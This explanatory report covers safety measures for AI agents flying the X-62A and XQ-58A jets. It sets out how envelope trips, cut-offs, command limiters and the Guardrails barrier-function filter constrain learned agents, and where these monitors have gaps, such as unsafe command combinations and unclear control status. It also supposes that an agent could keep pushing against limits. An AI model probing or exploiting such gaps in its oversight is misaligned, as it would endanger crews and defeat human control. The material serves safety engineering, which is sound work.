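Dogfights are risky even in normal F-16 flying. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, called dogfighting "inherently very dangerous" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* and cited dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. Limits on the jet's own speed, attitude and load factor do little to prevent collisions, so the team relied on separation rules and a cautious build-up for that.

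### The first flights and what the simulators had missed

The dogfighting agents came from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, or ACE, which had also run the AlphaDogfight Trials. A second programme, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, developed agents for navigation and for fights beyond visual range. Agents from both programmes flew on the X-62A in December 2022. Breaking Defense dates the first agent flight to December 9 and says the jet took off again less than two hours later with a completely different agent. The laboratory counts 12 flights that month, while figures given to Breaking Defense at the time add up to about 14.

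EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed the ACE agents flown in these first tests. All the opponents were simulated, so an agent could lose a fight or fly through an opponent without hurting anyone. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme had originally planned to fly smaller aircraft first. The X-62A let it skip that stage and save a year or more.

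The agents needed to learn more than structural limits before live flight. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the earlier agents had not yet learned to follow combat training rules or weapons engagement zones either.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, reported no major problems in the December flights but "some differences" from the simulations. DARPA didn't say what they were. Shield AI, a developer, gives the best public example in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots on the early flights found the company's agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. Shield AI had acquired the agent that made the head-on attacks when it bought Heron Systems in 2021.

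The pilots recommended a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the target. Shield AI doesn't give the formula, but a simple version would cap the closing speed at the distance divided by ten seconds. An attacker could then close at 300 feet per second from 3,000 feet away but only at 100 feet per second from 1,000 feet. It would take about 11 seconds to cover those 2,000 feet and would keep slowing down after that. An attacker that held 300 feet per second would cover them in under seven seconds and reach the target three seconds later.

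Shield AI's engineers built the pilots' constraint into training, and the company says that precision and safety improved at once, though it gives no figures. The earlier difference between simulation and flight may well have come from the lack of this constraint in the training objective, since the simulator's physics could have been accurate. A fast approach endangers nobody in simulation because there is no one in the other aircraft.

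Developers changed their agents almost daily during the test periods. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. Valpiani said in Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* that the team could upload changes while the jet waited by the runway and switch between versions of an agent in the air. This pace was acceptable because the safety case depended on the safety trips, which stayed the same.

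### The dogfights of September 2023

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 flown by a human pilot. Over two weeks of tests, the agent first defended, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes. Some fights started with one aircraft at a disadvantage.

The order makes sense as a safety measure. A defending agent mostly tries to get away from the other jet, whose human pilot controls how close the two aircraft come. An attacking agent controls the approach, and in a nose-to-nose pass neither side has much time to correct a mistake.

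Shield AI lists two of the conditions that would end a fight: descending below 10,000 feet, or coming within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft. The altitude floor is generous, at ten times the AlphaDogfight floor and eight times the height lost in the invented recovery above. The separation rule leaves much less time. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, cover 1,000 feet in less than six-tenths of a second, too little time for a safety pilot to rescue a head-on pass that has gone wrong. The rule can work only if the two aircraft are already on paths that miss each other, which is presumably why the team left head-on passes until last.

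According to the Air Force, the jets came no closer than 2,000 feet to each other, so the agents did not repeat the near-collisions of the AlphaDogfight Trials.

The results of the fights are not public. Hefron and Valpiani declined to give them, and Hefron cited classification. Shield AI says that before live flight it expected an agent to score kills in more than 90 percent of the fights it began on the offensive and to be killed in fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. It also measured smoothness of control and accuracy with the gun. These were entry requirements and don't show how the agents did against the human in the F-16.

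The agents also received data that an enemy would not provide. According to The War Zone's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI 'Brain'*, the Air Force later disclosed that the two jets had exchanged data directly the whole time. Search, who worked on an ACE team, writes that the agent received everything it needed to know about its adversary in fewer than 100 numbers. In this respect, the live fights were close to the simulated ones.

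### Two disputed figures

The X-62A's total of 21 flights should be read as including the dogfights, although Air & Space Forces Magazine says the aircraft completed those flights before the dogfights began. Defense News and Defense One spread the 21 flights over December 2022 to September 2023, and The War Zone divides them among three test windows. The third window was almost certainly the dogfights, because Defense News mentions flights in December, April and September, and the dogfights took place in September.

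The speed is less certain. Kohler writes that the jets came as close as 2,000 feet "at 1,200 miles per hour". Defense News interprets this as the speed at which the jets flew, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they flew at Mach 2, about 1,320 miles per hour at high altitude.

The figure of 1,200 miles per hour was most plausibly the closing speed of two aircraft, each doing about 600. Even at 9 g, a jet at 1,200 miles per hour would need a turning circle with a radius of about two miles, and two such aircraft could hardly stay within sight of each other. At 600 miles per hour, the radius falls to half a mile. This reading also fits a later flight in May 2024, when an agent flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in the X-62A against a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). However, none of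 the officials quoted on the dogfights called the figure a closing speed.

### Did the agents ever need stopping?

Kohler reports that the test pilots did not have to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The switch is one of two ways to take control of the X-62A from an agent. The other is an automatic trip, which gives the aircraft to the safety pilot without use of the switch. A campaign could therefore have dozens of trips and no manual disengagements, so Kohler's report does not show that the agents stayed away from the limits.

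The other accounts don't settle whether there were any automatic trips. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports Hefron saying that the pilots never had to take control away from the agent, which again describes a decision by the pilots. Defense News comes closest to ruling out trips when it says the pilots "never had to take over flying", since a trip does end with a pilot flying. But this looks like a paraphrase of the same briefing, so its wording isn't reliable enough to support a claim about the automatic system. Gray's description of a trip doesn't settle the question either, because a VISTA pilot could have learned what one feels like in the jet's earlier experiments.

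So the evidence supports only the claim that no pilot chose to disengage an agent during the dogfights. The number of automatic trips would be more informative, because it would show how often the agents reached the limits the school set for the jet. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force gave that number when announcing the results.

### Missile evasion in 2025

In the autumn of 2025, a project called Have Remy gave agents a different task, avoiding a simulated surface-to-air missile in a real aircraft. Students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin, whose agents had never directly controlled the X-62A before.

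Have Remy was mainly meant to test a way of moving agents from simulation to real flight. Lockheed trained dozens of them in simplified simulators that varied at random, a technique called domain randomisation. The simulated jet might respond a little faster in one run and a little slower in the next, so an agent has to learn a policy that works across the range. The designers hope that the real aircraft falls within that range. The best agents moved up to more detailed simulators, and at least five of them flew.

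Aerospace America reports half a dozen flights, and Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points. Each run ended when the agent evaded the missile, was hit by it or exceeded the safety parameters, and the crew then took the controls. Exceeding the safety parameters was therefore an expected way for a run to end, but neither account gives how often it happened.

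Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but one was not. A pilot who wants to turn left banks left and pulls, which points the wings' lift to the left. An agent that needed to go left banked right and pushed. Pushing reverses the lift so that it points out through the belly, which faces left when the jet is banked right. The aircraft went left, but the crew floated out of their seats under negative g as the turn became a dive. First Lieutenant James Wang, who was in the front seat for one of the flights, called it "extremely nauseating".

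Pilots avoid this manoeuvre largely because of how it affects the people aboard, so whether it was a mistake depends on whether anyone is aboard. An uncrewed aircraft might do well to keep using it.

A Lockheed executive told Defense One (2026) that the aircraft had responded in a "tactically appropriate way to keep the pilot alive". The people who ran the tests were more careful, telling Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether the agents would fly in the air as they had in simulation. They agreed that the agents did. They were not trying to show that the agents could dodge every missile, which was impossible in some of the scenarios.

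### Intercepts with live infrared data in 2026

Until 2026, agents on the X-62A had fought opponents that were simulated or that shared their position. In April 2026, in a project called Have Heat, an agent intercepted a real T-38 trainer that did not share its position. The agent used data from Lockheed's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor carried on the jet that finds aircraft by their heat. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 agent-flown intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground tests.

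This step is harder than it looks. A data link can supply the target's exact position and speed, but an infrared camera can lose a target that stands out poorly against the sky, as Search had pointed out a year earlier. The agent then has to act on old information or none. Search had also listed real sensors among the things missing from the X-62A's fights, so Have Heat filled a gap that people inside the programme had recognised.

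The result is still modest evidence about combat. An intercept means flying into a good position relative to the target, which need not involve a fight. Lockheed describes the intercepts as successful but doesn't say how many the agent attempted, how hard the T-38 tried to escape or whether any safety trips fired.

The school ran a second project, Have Holidays, in the same month. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* says the project put another company's agent on the jet and tested enhanced safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The announcement gives no results for those rules. The X-62A is due to receive a radar next, which would give its agents a second way to find a target that isn't reporting its own position.

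## The XQ-58A: a hazard analysis of limits and cut-offs on an uncrewed jet

On the X-62A, an instructor pilot in the back seat could always take over from the agent. The XQ-58A Valkyrie is uncrewed, so when learned agents first flew it, on July 25, 2023, the pilot who could take over was on the ground. A crewed F-15E fighter flew alongside.

The three-hour flight took place over the ranges of Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023) reports that the agents had previously flown ten times on the X-62A, after millions of hours of simulation. It also reports that an agent solved a "challenge problem" relevant to combat. The Air Force gave no details of the problem, according to TWZ's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat ‘Challenge Problem’ While Under AI Control*.

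Much more is public about the safeguards, thanks to the 2024 presentation by Bowers and Thomas. Before the flight, the test team used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for gaps in the safeguards.

The agent received the aircraft's state, the safety limits and data about external entities, and output load factor, roll rate and throttle commands. Because its inputs included the limits, it could in principle learn to fly differently near them. The jet and the agents came from separate programmes, which helps explain some of the gaps the team found.

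### Three groups of safeguards

The first group, in the aircraft, consisted of command limiters and envelope trips. The trips disabled the agent if the jet went outside set speed or altitude limits.

The second group was in the agent's own software. The agent was trained to stay within limits, and a second set of cut-offs made it disable itself if it exceeded those limits.

The third group consisted of test procedures. The remote pilot could disable the agent at any time and was to do so if the aircraft exceeded any abort limit. The team also received a briefing on unsafe things the agent might do. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI testing, later said that people had to "give it some space" while it manoeuvred because it might fly differently from a human (Demarest (2024), in *AI-enabled Valkyrie drone teases future of US Air Force fleet*).

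Four defences guarded against a descent below the altitude limit: the agent's training, its self-disable function, the aircraft's trip and the remote pilot. They were not fully independent, because the agent got its state and limit data from the aircraft's flight computer. A wrong altitude there could defeat both the self-disable function and the aircraft's trip, and could also mislead the remote pilot.

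### How STPA works

Traditional hazard analysis breaks a system into components and estimates how likely each one is to fail. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that this misses accidents in which nothing breaks. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. Engineers knew the sensors would produce false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software mistook the signals for touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

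STPA treats safety as a matter of control. It has four steps:

1. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as two aircraft flying too close together.
2. The team draws a control structure. This diagram shows every person and program that can give commands, what each one controls, and what feedback each one receives.
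3. For every command, the team looks for *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe if the controller omits it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. The team works out why a controller might take each unsafe action. A controller has a decision rule and a *process model*, its internal picture of the situation. The handbook calls the contents of this picture beliefs, even when the controller is software. Missing or misleading feedback can make them wrong.

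The presentation works through a teaching example based on aircraft like the X-47B, an uncrewed jet that can land itself on an aircraft carrier. Nothing like the example happened on the XQ-58A. It concerns the waveoff, a command to abort a landing. Aborting is normally the cautious choice, but it becomes an unsafe control action when the aircraft has too little fuel left for another attempt.

The software in the example is set to wave off immediately if the crosswind is too high. It has no measurement of the wind at the landing site, so it uses sideslip, the angle at which air meets the aircraft from one side. Sideslip is high at altitude, so the software registers a dangerous crosswind at the landing site and aborts before it can take another measurement lower down.

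A remote operator could still prevent the loss by sending a command that forces a landing. But the operator has a ground report that the crosswind is acceptable, and can see that fuel is low. Both suggest that the aircraft is about to land. The software does not send the operator its own crosswind estimate, so the abort comes without warning. The operator may then request another landing, which the software will abort again while the fuel runs down.

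A search for broken parts would find nothing, because the software follows its rule and the operator draws a reasonable conclusion from the information available. STPA points to several repairs: showing the operator the software's crosswind estimate, giving the software the wind measured on the ground, or changing its rule when fuel is low.

### An agent that "could do anything at any time"

The XQ-58A team held three sessions, lasting four, five and two days, with training in the first two. The first session covered the aircraft alone, and the others added the agent. The team focused on flight test operations rather than the system's internal design. According to the abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, the team did this work after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, so those assessments had left open the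 gaps it found.

Hobbs (2022) and six co-authors had already applied STPA to such an agent, a neural-network wingman flying in formation, with runtime assurance to prevent collisions and enforce a geofence.

Bowers and Thomas describe the XQ-58A's agent as a black box that "could do anything at any time", and ask whether the safeguards around it could handle every situation that resulted. As in the Simplex arrangement, the analysis then holds for any agent. Under this assumption, the team could not rely on the agent's training, even after millions of hours of simulation, and it would be hard to justify relying on its self-disable function. Safety therefore depended on the aircraft's own mechanisms and the people on the test.

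The control structure included four people. A test conductor directed the flight and could call it off. The remote pilot flew the jet when the agent did not. An autonomy operator loaded the agent's tasks and could disable it, and a chase pilot reported weather and nearby aircraft by radio. The aircraft's automatic cut-off and the agent's self-disable function could also remove the agent from control, so the team had two human and two automatic ways to do so.

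### Safe commands that add up to a dangerous manoeuvre

The team's first finding, mentioned earlier, was that the command limiters let through unsafe combinations of inputs and growing oscillations. An invented example shows how an oscillation can build. Suppose the limiter allows roll rates of up to 100 degrees per second in either direction, and the aircraft follows each command immediately. The agent starts with the wings level, keeps the load factor at 1 g and holds each roll command for two seconds.

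| Roll-rate command (degrees per second) | Bank angle after two seconds | Share of the weight supported by lift |
|---|---|---|
| 15 right | 30° right | 87% |
| 30 left | 30° left | 87% |
| 45 right | 60° right | 50% |
| 60 left | 60° left | 50% |
| 75 right | 90° right | 0% |
| 90 left | 90° left | 0% |

After 12 seconds the jet is rolling steeply from side to side and losing height, and the limiter has not changed any commands. An agent might cause this if the real aircraft responded more slowly than the simulated one. It would see too little effect from its first correction, add more, overshoot and correct harder the other way.

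Combinations can cause trouble faster. Suppose that the limiter also allows load factors between 0 and 4 g, and the agent commands 3 g with the wings level. Lift then exceeds weight by 2 g, and the jet climbs about 88 metres in three seconds. If the agent first rolls at 60 degrees per second for two seconds, the bank angle is 120 degrees and the lift points partly towards the ground. The vertical acceleration becomes

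$$3g\cos 120^\circ - g = -2.5g.$$

The same 3 g command now takes the jet down about 110 metres in three seconds and leaves it descending at about 74 metres per second. (This ignores height lost during the roll and treats the lift as pointing in a fixed direction.) Fighter pilots routinely roll past vertical and pull when they have height to spare, so banning the combination outright would be a poor solution. A useful safeguard has to account for bank angle and altitude, which a device that checks the size of one command at a time can't do.

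Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres. The MIT AeroAstro abstract mentions new mitigations the team created for this gap but doesn't describe them.

### A cut-off that was hard to test

The second finding was that the team could not easily change the altitude and airspeed bounds of the aircraft's automatic cut-off, so they could not test the cut-off without flying up to the real limits.

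If the cut-off fired at 1,000 feet, the team would have to fly the jet that low to test it, and a failure there would leave little time to recover. Raising the bound to 10,000 feet for one flight would let the team run the same test with 9,000 feet more altitude in which to recover. Ground tests could check the logic but would give less assurance about the whole sequence of disabling the agent, steadying the jet and handing it over.

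Fixed bounds were also a problem because they might not match the operating envelope cleared for a particular test. If the team was cleared to fly down to 10,000 feet, a cut-off set at 1,000 feet would let the agent descend 9,000 feet below the cleared limit before the cut-off triggered. According to the abstract, the XQ-58A's original mechanisms could not easily enforce the cleared envelope, so the aircraft needed a new mechanism.

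Bowers and Thomas recommended flexible limits and wanted testers to join the design work earlier. The X-62A had an advantage here because its safety trips had been in use for decades before an agent was installed.

### Who is flying?

The third finding was that the remote pilot had no direct indication of the agent's status or actions. The pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent was in control only if it had also requested control and the flight computer had accepted the request.

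A pilot might therefore wait for the agent to turn away from a boundary when it had never taken control, or try to steer against it without realizing that the agent was flying. The abstract calls some of the scenarios that arose from this confusion "potentially catastrophic".

This gap undermines the manual cut-off, because a pilot has to know that the agent is in control to judge whether to disable it. The cut-off otherwise looks like the most dependable safeguard, since it does not require anyone to predict what the agent will do. The control structure includes a yes-or-no signal for whether the agent was in control, but it apparently went to the autonomy operator, so the pilot would have had to ask. At 200 metres per second, the aircraft would travel 600 metres during a three-second exchange.

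The recommended repair was simple: give the remote pilot an unambiguous indication of the agent's status.

A very different aircraft had almost the same flaw. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, analysed a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320. An indicator on the ground showed that the guidance software was healthy and able to take control, but not whether it had taken control. Any aircraft that passes control between a person and a program can have this problem, even without a learned agent.

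The abstract also reports that the scripted manoeuvre for handing the aircraft from the agent to the pilot introduced risks of its own, a finding the later presentation doesn't list separately. Bringing roll and pitch to zero could be dangerous if the agent was turning away from a boundary, because levelling the wings would stop the turn and leave the jet flying towards it. Zero pitch can also make the jet descend. If the wing needs to meet the air at 4 degrees to support the aircraft, the jet will settle into a 4-degree descent with its nose on the horizon. At 200 metres per second, it would lose about 14 metres of height every second. Both cases are hypothetical, but they show how a recovery that suits one emergency can be wrong for another.

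### "Effective but imperfect"

Bowers and Thomas judged the three groups of safeguards "effective but imperfect". The aircraft's own mechanisms would not have prevented all the likely problems. Test procedures could cover the rest, but they tended to restrict more than necessary. For example, a team might raise the minimum altitude for the whole flight to guard against one bad combination of roll and pull, which would also rule out many harmless manoeuvres.

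The design was already fixed by the time of the analysis, so some problems got what the presentation calls "band-aids". The presentation's main recommendation is to use STPA during design, when adding a signal to the pilot's display is still easy. For a detailed analysis, it recommends at least five days, preferably in person, with the test team, the operators, engineers who know the system and, if possible, an STPA expert.

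Hamilton said that the July flight had "proved out" the multi-layer safety framework. That claim is too strong for one three-hour flight. A flight can show that the layers work together in normal use, but it tests a cut-off only if the cut-off activates, and the laboratory didn't say in its announcement whether any did. The analysis provides better evidence about rare situations because they didn't have to occur to be analyzed.

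### What STPA can miss

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that, unlike worn-out parts, software and people do not fail at random, so a failure rate for them means little. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that expert judgement may be the best guide where data are scarce, though it acknowledges that critics may find the method subjective. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that leaving out probabilities helped in practice, because their team could not dismiss a scenario by saying that an operator would never do such a thing. Without probabilities, though, the XQ-58A analysis can't show whether a growing oscillation was likely on one flight in ten or one in a million.

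A team may also fail to think of every situation in which a command is dangerous, even though the handbook says that its four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal version of the last step, partly because newcomers get stuck and partly to help reviewers find missing scenarios. The volume of material makes a complete analysis harder. McCafferty and Bumgardner found 73 unsafe control actions among 33 commands on their model aircraft, even after leaving out component failures and most internal commands. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items in an analysis can grow exponentially.

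Learned agents make the last step especially hard because a neural network has no rule an analyst can point to, like the one that aborts the landing in the carrier example. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL-STPA* that analysing every possible state and action of a network quickly becomes intractable. They divide a mission into phases and test the trained agent in each one with added sensor noise, delays and wind. In their demonstration, a simulated delivery drone had to cross open air, avoid obstacles in a forest and land. The tests can reveal weaknesses that a black-box analysis would miss, and engineers can then change the training to correct them, but the method can't guarantee that a network is safe. The XQ-58A team avoided the difficulty by assuming the worst about the agent.

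STPA also can't replace ordinary engineering checks. McCafferty and Bumgardner could not use it to determine whether they had chosen the right batteries, and they found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures with it. This seems to conflict with the handbook's claim that STPA found every cause that older methods found, and more, in all the comparisons made. A difference in scope may partly explain the conflict, since the model aircraft's team already had a separate analysis of component failures and chose not to repeat it.

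Much of the favourable evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Thomas co-wrote the handbook, the XQ-58A study and a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). In that report, specialists from several aviation authorities used STPA to find real design flaws that other teams had overlooked, though according to the report, success usually depends on an experienced facilitator. McCafferty and Bumgardner, who are more independent, also concluded that STPA was likely to find more risks than the usual process, while taking significantly more time. The XQ-58A findings depend less on anyone's opinion of the method, because an engineer can check each one against the design of the limiter, the cut-off or the pilot's display.

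## Guardrails on the X-62A: limits that blend in gradually

The XQ-58A's safeguards could only clip a single command or remove the agent from control. Guardrails, a program that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A in September 2024, intervenes gradually. When the aircraft is far from any limit, the program leaves the pilot's commands almost unchanged. As the aircraft nears a limit, the program mixes in a growing share of a pre-planned escape manoeuvre. This was meant to let the jet keep flying at the edge of its operating envelope, where the X-62A's own safety trips would have ended the test.

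The article presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both human pilots and AI-based controllers, but a human pilot flew every test it reports, and no learned agent took part.

### Turning a limit into a number

Each limit in Guardrails has a safety function, $h$, which is positive inside the limit, zero at it and negative beyond it. For altitude limits, $h$ is the aircraft's height above the floor or below the ceiling. When several limits apply, the program uses the smallest $h$. At 21,000 feet, with a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the margins are 2,300 and 1,700 feet, so the program uses 1,700. The geofence margin is based on the time left before the aircraft would reach the boundary, so designers have to put the margins on a common scale before comparing them.

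A positive $h$ means that the aircraft is in an allowed state, which may not be a safe one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. For a car at distance $d$ with speed $v$ and braking $a$, the margin that matters is

$$d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Braking at 1 g, this car needs about 330 feet to stop, so its real margin is about minus 330 feet.

A control barrier function is a safety function with this kind of foresight built in. At every point inside the limit, the aircraft must have some permitted command that satisfies

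$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is zero at the limit and grows with the margin. If $\alpha(h)$ is $0.1h$ per second, a margin of 1,000 feet may shrink by up to 100 feet per second, and a margin of 100 feet by only 10. The simple rule suggested earlier for Shield AI's agent, which capped closing speed at the distance divided by ten seconds, has the same form. At the limit itself, the permitted rate of approach is zero, so the aircraft can't cross.

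*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) describes the standard filter. At each moment, a computer solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to what the pilot asked for among those that satisfy the inequality.

Finding a function that qualifies is difficult. Height above the floor doesn't qualify, because a command can't instantly change how fast the aircraft is sinking. An aircraft 100 metres above the floor and sinking at 50 metres per second is losing margin at that rate whatever it commands at that instant. The rule above allows it to lose only 10 metres per second, so no command satisfies the rule. A function that works has to account for speed, attitude and the limits on the controls, and mathematicians have no general method for finding one for a system as complicated as a jet.

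### An escape route checked in flight

Guardrails avoids this search by choosing one escape manoeuvre in advance and repeatedly checking whether it is still available. This backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction is shorter. The states in which the aircraft has completed the turn form the *backup set*. From any of them, the aircraft can fly away from the boundary indefinitely.

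That last step works for a straight boundary like the one in the tests. In an enclosed area, flying away from one side means flying towards another, so the backup would have to end differently. The backup in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) ends in a circle.

As a Simplex monitor does, the program checks the route by simulating it, here for $T$ seconds. If $\hat{x}(s)$ is the predicted state after $s$ seconds, the predicted margin is

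$$h_I = \min\Bigl\{\min_{0 \le s \le T} h(\hat{x}(s)),\; h_b(\hat{x}(T))\Bigr\}.$$

The first part is the smallest margin along the predicted path. The second, $h_b$, is positive if the path ends inside the backup set. The predicted safe set consists of all states where $h_I$ is at least zero.

The descent at 50 metres per second, which takes 127 metres to level off, shows the difference between the two margins. At 300 metres above the floor, $h$ is 300 and $h_I$ is 173. At 100 metres, $h$ is still positive at 100, but $h_I$ is −27 because the aircraft can no longer level off above the floor.

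For a geofence, the predicted margin depends on how tightly the backup turns. A load-factor limit restricts this, because a level turn at bank angle $\phi$ needs $N_z = 1/\cos\phi$. If $N_z$ can't exceed 4, the bank angle in a level turn can't exceed about 75.5 degrees, since 4 g of lift can't hold the aircraft up in a steeper bank. The table gives figures for level turns at 200 metres per second.

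| Bank angle | Load factor | Turn radius | Time to turn through 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.4 g | 4.08 km | 32 seconds |
| 60° | 2 g | 2.35 km | 18 seconds |
| 75.5° | 4 g | 1.05 km | 8 seconds |

A jet flying straight at a geofence needs one full turn radius to avoid crossing it, so a backup turn at 60 degrees of bank has to start about 12 seconds before the jet would otherwise cross. A jet approaching at 30 degrees to the boundary needs only about 315 metres. A fixed warning distance would be too short for the first approach or needlessly long for the second, but simulating the escape turn gives the right distance for both.

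The choice of backup also determines how much airspace the pilot or agent can use. A filter with a 45-degree backup must reserve about 4 kilometres in front of the boundary, even if the aircraft could have turned within a quarter of that distance. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) found in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that a good backup can bring the predicted safe set close to the largest possible one in many practical problems.

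### Mixing two commands

A Simplex monitor would use the predicted margin to decide when to switch controllers. Guardrails uses it to set the proportions of a mixture:

$$k = (1-\lambda)\,k_{\text{desired}} + \lambda\,k_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,\,h_I)}.$$

Here $k_{\text{desired}}$ is the command from the pilot or agent, and $\lambda$ is the backup's share of control. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly that share fades with distance from the limit. As an example with invented figures, suppose $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre, the pilot commands 0.5 g to push the nose down, and the backup commands 2 g to level off.

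| Predicted margin | Backup's share, $\lambda$ | Command sent to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 173 metres | 3% | 0.55 g |
| 50 metres | 37% | 1.05 g |
| 10 metres | 82% | 1.73 g |
| 0 metres | 100% | 2 g |

In the first row, the pilot would hardly notice the change. By the second, the push no longer makes the aircraft sink faster.

The safety proof depends only on the last row. To leave the predicted safe set, the aircraft would first have to reach its edge, where $h_I$ is zero, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control. The prediction has already shown that the backup keeps the aircraft within every limit from that state, so the aircraft can't leave the set. As with Simplex, this holds whatever the pilot or agent commands. The blended command also stays within the permitted range, because any weighted average of two commands between 0.2 and 4 g is between 0.2 and 4 g.

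Blending takes less computation than optimisation. An optimising filter has to compute how the whole predicted path would change if the present state were slightly different. For the eight-variable aircraft model in the simulation by van Wijk and colleagues, that means solving 72 equations together at every step, while blending needs only the eight that predict the path.

The method came from drone racing, where the computer has to be tiny. Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, ran it on a 10-gram microcontroller. In one test, a pilot flew a drone at a virtual wall at 104 kilometres per hour and kept pushing. The drone began to brake 15 metres away and came no closer than 1.7 metres. With an earlier version, the drone tended to get stuck near the boundary because the backup only stopped it there, which left the pilot with no control to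 fly away. The 2022 backup moves the drone back from the boundary, which returns some control to the pilot.

### The tests of September 2024

Between September 9 and 20, 2024, the X-62A made five flights with Guardrails and completed 14 test points. The team told the pilots to try to break the limits. Before these flights, researchers had studied control barrier functions for full-size aircraft only in theory and simulation. For example, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) had simulated an optimising filter that handled both tasks.

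The load-factor test set limits of 0.2 and 4 g. The pilot pulled hard on the stick, asking for far more than 4 g. Guardrails handled this with an ordinary command limiter, without prediction or blending. The limited command never exceeded 4 g, but the measured load factor did, by a fraction of a g.

The altitude test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet, climbed and pushed against the ceiling, then descended and pushed against the floor. The jet crossed neither limit. The backup's share of control stayed below 100 percent throughout, so the pilot always had some. The backup's share fell quickly to zero when the pilot steered away from the ceiling.

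In the first geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. After about 25 seconds, Guardrails' commands began to differ sharply from the pilot's, and the jet banked until it was flying parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden side, but the jet hardly rolled because the backup had nearly full control by then.

Other tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot approached the geofence with the nose about five degrees down, so the jet would reach the boundary and the floor at about the same time. Guardrails banked it to about 60 degrees and commanded between 1 and 3 g, which turned it away and stopped the descent. In another, the jet banked to 75 degrees under a 4 g limit. A level turn at that angle takes 3.86 g, so the upward force from a 4 g pull is only about 3.5 percent more than the aircraft's weight. A jet in that bank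 can barely climb away from the floor unless it rolls back towards level, which would widen its turn and bring it closer to the geofence. The last reported test lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to break all the limits.

Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100 percent. That is fair for altitude and position, since the aircraft never crossed a floor, ceiling or geofence in the published results. For load factor it is true only if the small overshoots don't count. (Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety software.)

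### Bobbing at the floor, acting early and losing speed

While the pilot pushed against the floor, feedback between the margin and the mixture made the jet bob gently up and down for most of a minute. As the jet sank, the backup's share grew and the jet pulled up. This increased the margin, so the pilot's share grew again and the jet sank. Each correction came late because the load factor takes time to follow a command, and altitude takes even longer to respond to load factor.

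Van Wijk and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Guardrails, found a worse version of this in simulation. Their aircraft flew at 200 metres per second with a nominal controller that kept steering it towards a geofence. The blended filter kept the aircraft out, but the backup's share of control jumped between 0 and 100 percent and the aircraft rolled repeatedly from side to side. An optimising filter was smooth in the same situation.

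The drone paper's comparison on a simulated pendulum gave the opposite result. The optimising filter oscillated near the limit, and the blend did not. That oscillation came from numerical problems in the optimiser, while the aircraft's came from a pilot and a backup pulling in opposite directions. The second cause matters more for a learned agent, which may push against the boundary for the whole flight if its objective rewards something beyond it.

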